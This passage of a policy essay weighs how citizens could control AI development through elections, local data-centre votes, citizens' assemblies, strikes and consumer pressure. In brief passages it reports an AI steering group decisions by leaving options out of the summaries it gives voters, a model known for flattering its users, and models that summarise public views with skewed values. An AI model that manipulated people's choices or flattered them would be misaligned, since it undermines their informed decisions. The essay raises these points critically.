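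It is also hard to say when the public should give its permission. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. No single event marks when AI reaches that level, and experts already disagree about whether it has. Permission would therefore have to apply to something officials can observe, such as the start of a large training run or the release of a model.

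### What citizens would need

To have agency, citizens need real options, enough knowledge to tell them apart, a way to choose, and an effect on what happens. If one of these is missing, the others may not help. For example, a town's vote on a data centre can be fair and well informed but still come too late because the data centre is already running.

Options can also disappear without anyone noticing. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model of groups that make decisions with AI's help. The AI can replace the people in the group, join them as a member, or control the agenda by determining which options they see. Suppose 60 of 100 people want to license AI developers, 25 want to ban AGI and 15 want no new rules. If an AI's summary lists only the last two options, everyone can vote freely, but 60 people can't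 vote for what they want.

The table rates four recent cases. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Real options | Knowledge | Channel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections, November 2026 | Some | Weak: AI was one issue among many | Strong | Not yet known |
| Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | Usually build or don't build | Mixed | Strong where the vote was binding | Strong locally, small for AI as a whole |
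| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | Many | Good | Weak | Unclear |
| Hollywood writers' strike, 2023 | Several | Strong: writers knew their own work | Strong | Strong in one industry |

### Elections

Before the US elections of November 2026, the AI industry funded super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums. The super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a group that favours regulating AI, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

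The results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Republicans did badly in general. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. Many of the industry's candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertising. People also choose candidates based on taxes, healthcare and other issues, so it's hard to tell from a vote what the voter wants done about AI.

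Money can also affect which options voters get. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a law to regulate AI, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future, the fund backed by Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen, spent $7.6 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Voters could choose between positions on regulation, but people with a stake in AI paid for much of what they heard about both. Bores warned that such spending would discourage other politicians from regulating AI. If he is right, voters will have fewer candidates who offer to regulate it.

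### Votes on data centres

Local votes give citizens a more direct choice. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 local contests that Bonatesta counts. They approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones. They rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four in Wilmington, Ohio, that would have rezoned residential land for industry.

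Nine of the 40 were not binding. In Joliet, Illinois, for instance, nearly 80% of voters opposed data centres for AI in an advisory vote (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*), but the city council can still approve them. The 41 contests are also not a fair sample of American opinion, because data centres are more likely to reach the ballot where people already object to them.

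The one exception was Harwood, a town of about 940 people in North Dakota, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a proposal to require steps such as independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. A data centre was already under construction there. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the proposal, told Rogelberg (2026, *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*) that residents had heard about the data centre only three weeks before work began in September 2025. Two months before that, the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer, Applied Digital. The company says it gives residents many opportunities to learn about its projects before building them.

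Harwood's residents had a proper channel, but they couldn't use it until 14 months after construction had started. They were also voting on how the town would review projects, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of them wanted the data centre.

Local votes have some effect on the industry. Rogelberg reports that companies including OpenAI are trying to rebrand their data centres and promising benefits to the communities that accept them. But a developer that one town turns away can go to another, as Wing went to Queensland. If enough places refuse, building will become slower and more expensive. Even then, a town can decide only about its own land, water, noise and electricity, not about which model a company trains or how powerful that model may be.

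### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a small group of people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study a question and make recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met to discuss AI. They agreed on 20 proposals, which appear in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Assembly members can learn much more about a subject than most voters have time to. But a university centre started this assembly (EPFL AI Center, *AI, good servant, bad master*), and a university can't turn proposals into law.

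A government can give citizens a better channel by setting up an assembly. In Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, voters approved a constitutional change that a citizens' assembly had recommended. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI (Fine Gael, 2026, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*). But official backing doesn't guarantee that an assembly's proposals will be adopted. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

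AI companies have held their own public consultations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a 2023 consultation in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans. They trained a model on those principles, and it was less biased than the standard version in some areas. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" setting out how Claude should behave. A small internal team wrote it with advice from a few outside experts and Claude itself, but the public did not take part.

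Lazar and Pascal warned that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that asks for opinions still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Lazar and Pascal want much stronger public oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the companies' research.

Landemore proposes to consult far more people. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and shouldn't do, and models would draft a statement from the answers. People would then discuss it online. Finally, national assemblies and a global one could approve, change or replace it. The first stage is quick, but it relies on the companies' models to summarise what people want. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist in which 25 models often showed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. RAND's worry about agenda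 control applies here, because few people would notice if a summary left out their preferred option.

Human deliberation can filter out options too. Audrey Tang describes an online assembly of 44 tables, each with ten people, in which only ideas that everyone at a table could live with went forward. Tang considers it an advantage that drastic proposals don't get through, and for many questions it is. But a ban on AGI is a drastic proposal, so an assembly run this way might never consider one, even though Lazar and Pascal think a democracy should be free to refuse AGI.

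### Refusing to work or buy

Workers can refuse without anyone's permission. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, though writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The strike met all four conditions because the writers understood their own work, had a union to bargain for them, and could stop production.

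The contract did not slow the development of AI, and few workers are in such a strong position. The rest would have to negotiate before AI can do their jobs. The AI company employees who signed the letter on pacing have more direct influence over AGI, but they are a tiny part of the public.

Customers can also act quickly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and within days the company gave paying customers access to the old model again. Paying gave them a way to influence the company, but they used it to bring back a model known for flattering its users, so consumer pressure won't necessarily make AI safer.

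### Can humanity choose at all?

Even if citizens everywhere had these powers, humanity might not be able to do what they wanted. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue that people are good at steering small or medium-scale efforts, such as constructing a building or running a vaccination campaign, but poor at steering the world as a whole. For example, many people find factory farming repugnant, yet it grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat.

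To steer on that scale, a powerful person or group would have to foresee how new forces will develop, care about the long term and be able to coordinate. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the world falls far short on all three, but they regard each as a matter of degree. They think a democracy with well-informed voters could also steer this way, so a single ruler isn't necessary.

The difficulty of coordinating is a serious problem for anyone who says "we can choose". It is also a problem for Barnett and colleagues, because their comparison with a stream assumes that humanity will always be as uncoordinated as it is now. People, unlike water, can build institutions that help them act together. In 1945 no country let international inspectors into its nuclear plants, and now the great majority do. Past failures to coordinate are therefore weaker evidence about the future than Barnett and colleagues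 suppose. However, the nuclear inspection system took decades to build, and there may not be that much time to build one for AI.

AI itself might speed this up. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that AI assistants could negotiate on people's behalf and bring them agreements to approve. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations negotiated separately with every other, they would need 18,528 sets of talks (193 × 192 / 2), far more than diplomats could manage. But slowing AI depends mostly on the United States and China, which are already talking but lack a way to check on each other.

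An AI inspector would be more useful for that. It could examine a data centre, report only whether the owner had broken an agreement, and then be deleted along with any secrets it had learned. Forethought hopes that similar technology will help people trust agreements that nobody can enforce today. This could ease the fear that verifying a pause would require intrusive surveillance. But neither government is likely to accept an inspector that the other's companies built.

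AI could also make coordination easier in a way that harms citizens. If machines do most of the work, leaders will depend less on workers' cooperation and have less reason to share power with them. Leaders might also use AI to manage a whole country without deputies who could refuse an order. Humanity would then be better able to choose its future, but very few people would make that choice.

### Objections to letting the public decide

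Voters might choose to speed AI up, perhaps in the hope of cures or higher incomes, although some people support democratic control because they expect the public to slow it down. Lazar and Pascal accept that the public might want AGI and discuss how it could then be developed democratically. Supporting democratic control means supporting the voters' right to decide, even when you disagree with their choice. But a majority's approval wouldn't make AGI safe, and it would count for less if the decision could never be reversed, because later voters would have no say.

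Another objection is that most citizens know too little about AI. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, responds by dividing the work between experts and citizens. Experts should diagnose technical failures, which need quick and specialised analysis. Citizens should decide how much risk is acceptable, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials acted properly. This is a sensible division, though experts would still have a lot of power. If citizens decide that a 1% risk of catastrophe is too high, experts still have to estimate the risk, and their estimates differ enormously, so citizens would need to hear from experts who disagree with each other.

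A harder problem is that decisions made in the United States and China affect people who can't vote there. About four in five people live in neither country, and China's own citizens can't vote their government out. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Landemore thinks a global statement of principles could gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, even if no court could enforce it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to safety research or chips. That threat could sway a small country, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

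In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) give governments a more selfish reason to listen. They think each side would slow down if it could trust the other to do the same. Evaluators engaged by the companies can't give a rival government that assurance, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would still depend on technical evaluators. It is also doubtful that Beijing would let Chinese members speak freely.

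Finally, if campaigners concentrate on the few places where pressure has the most effect, they may hand control to the few people in charge there. A regulator that can block any advanced model could favour companies with good lobbyists, or use that power to punish the president's critics. David Sacks's warning about regulatory capture is partly about this danger. But without such a regulator, control still rests with a handful of executives, who already make these decisions and whom the public can't vote out.

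Legislators can reduce the danger by dividing the power. The regulator could publish its reasons for each decision, companies could appeal to a court, and a citizens' assembly could review the regulator's record each year. Congress could also make the regulator's powers expire after several years unless it voted to renew them. Voters could then object before each renewal vote, although AI companies could also lobby for the powers to lapse.
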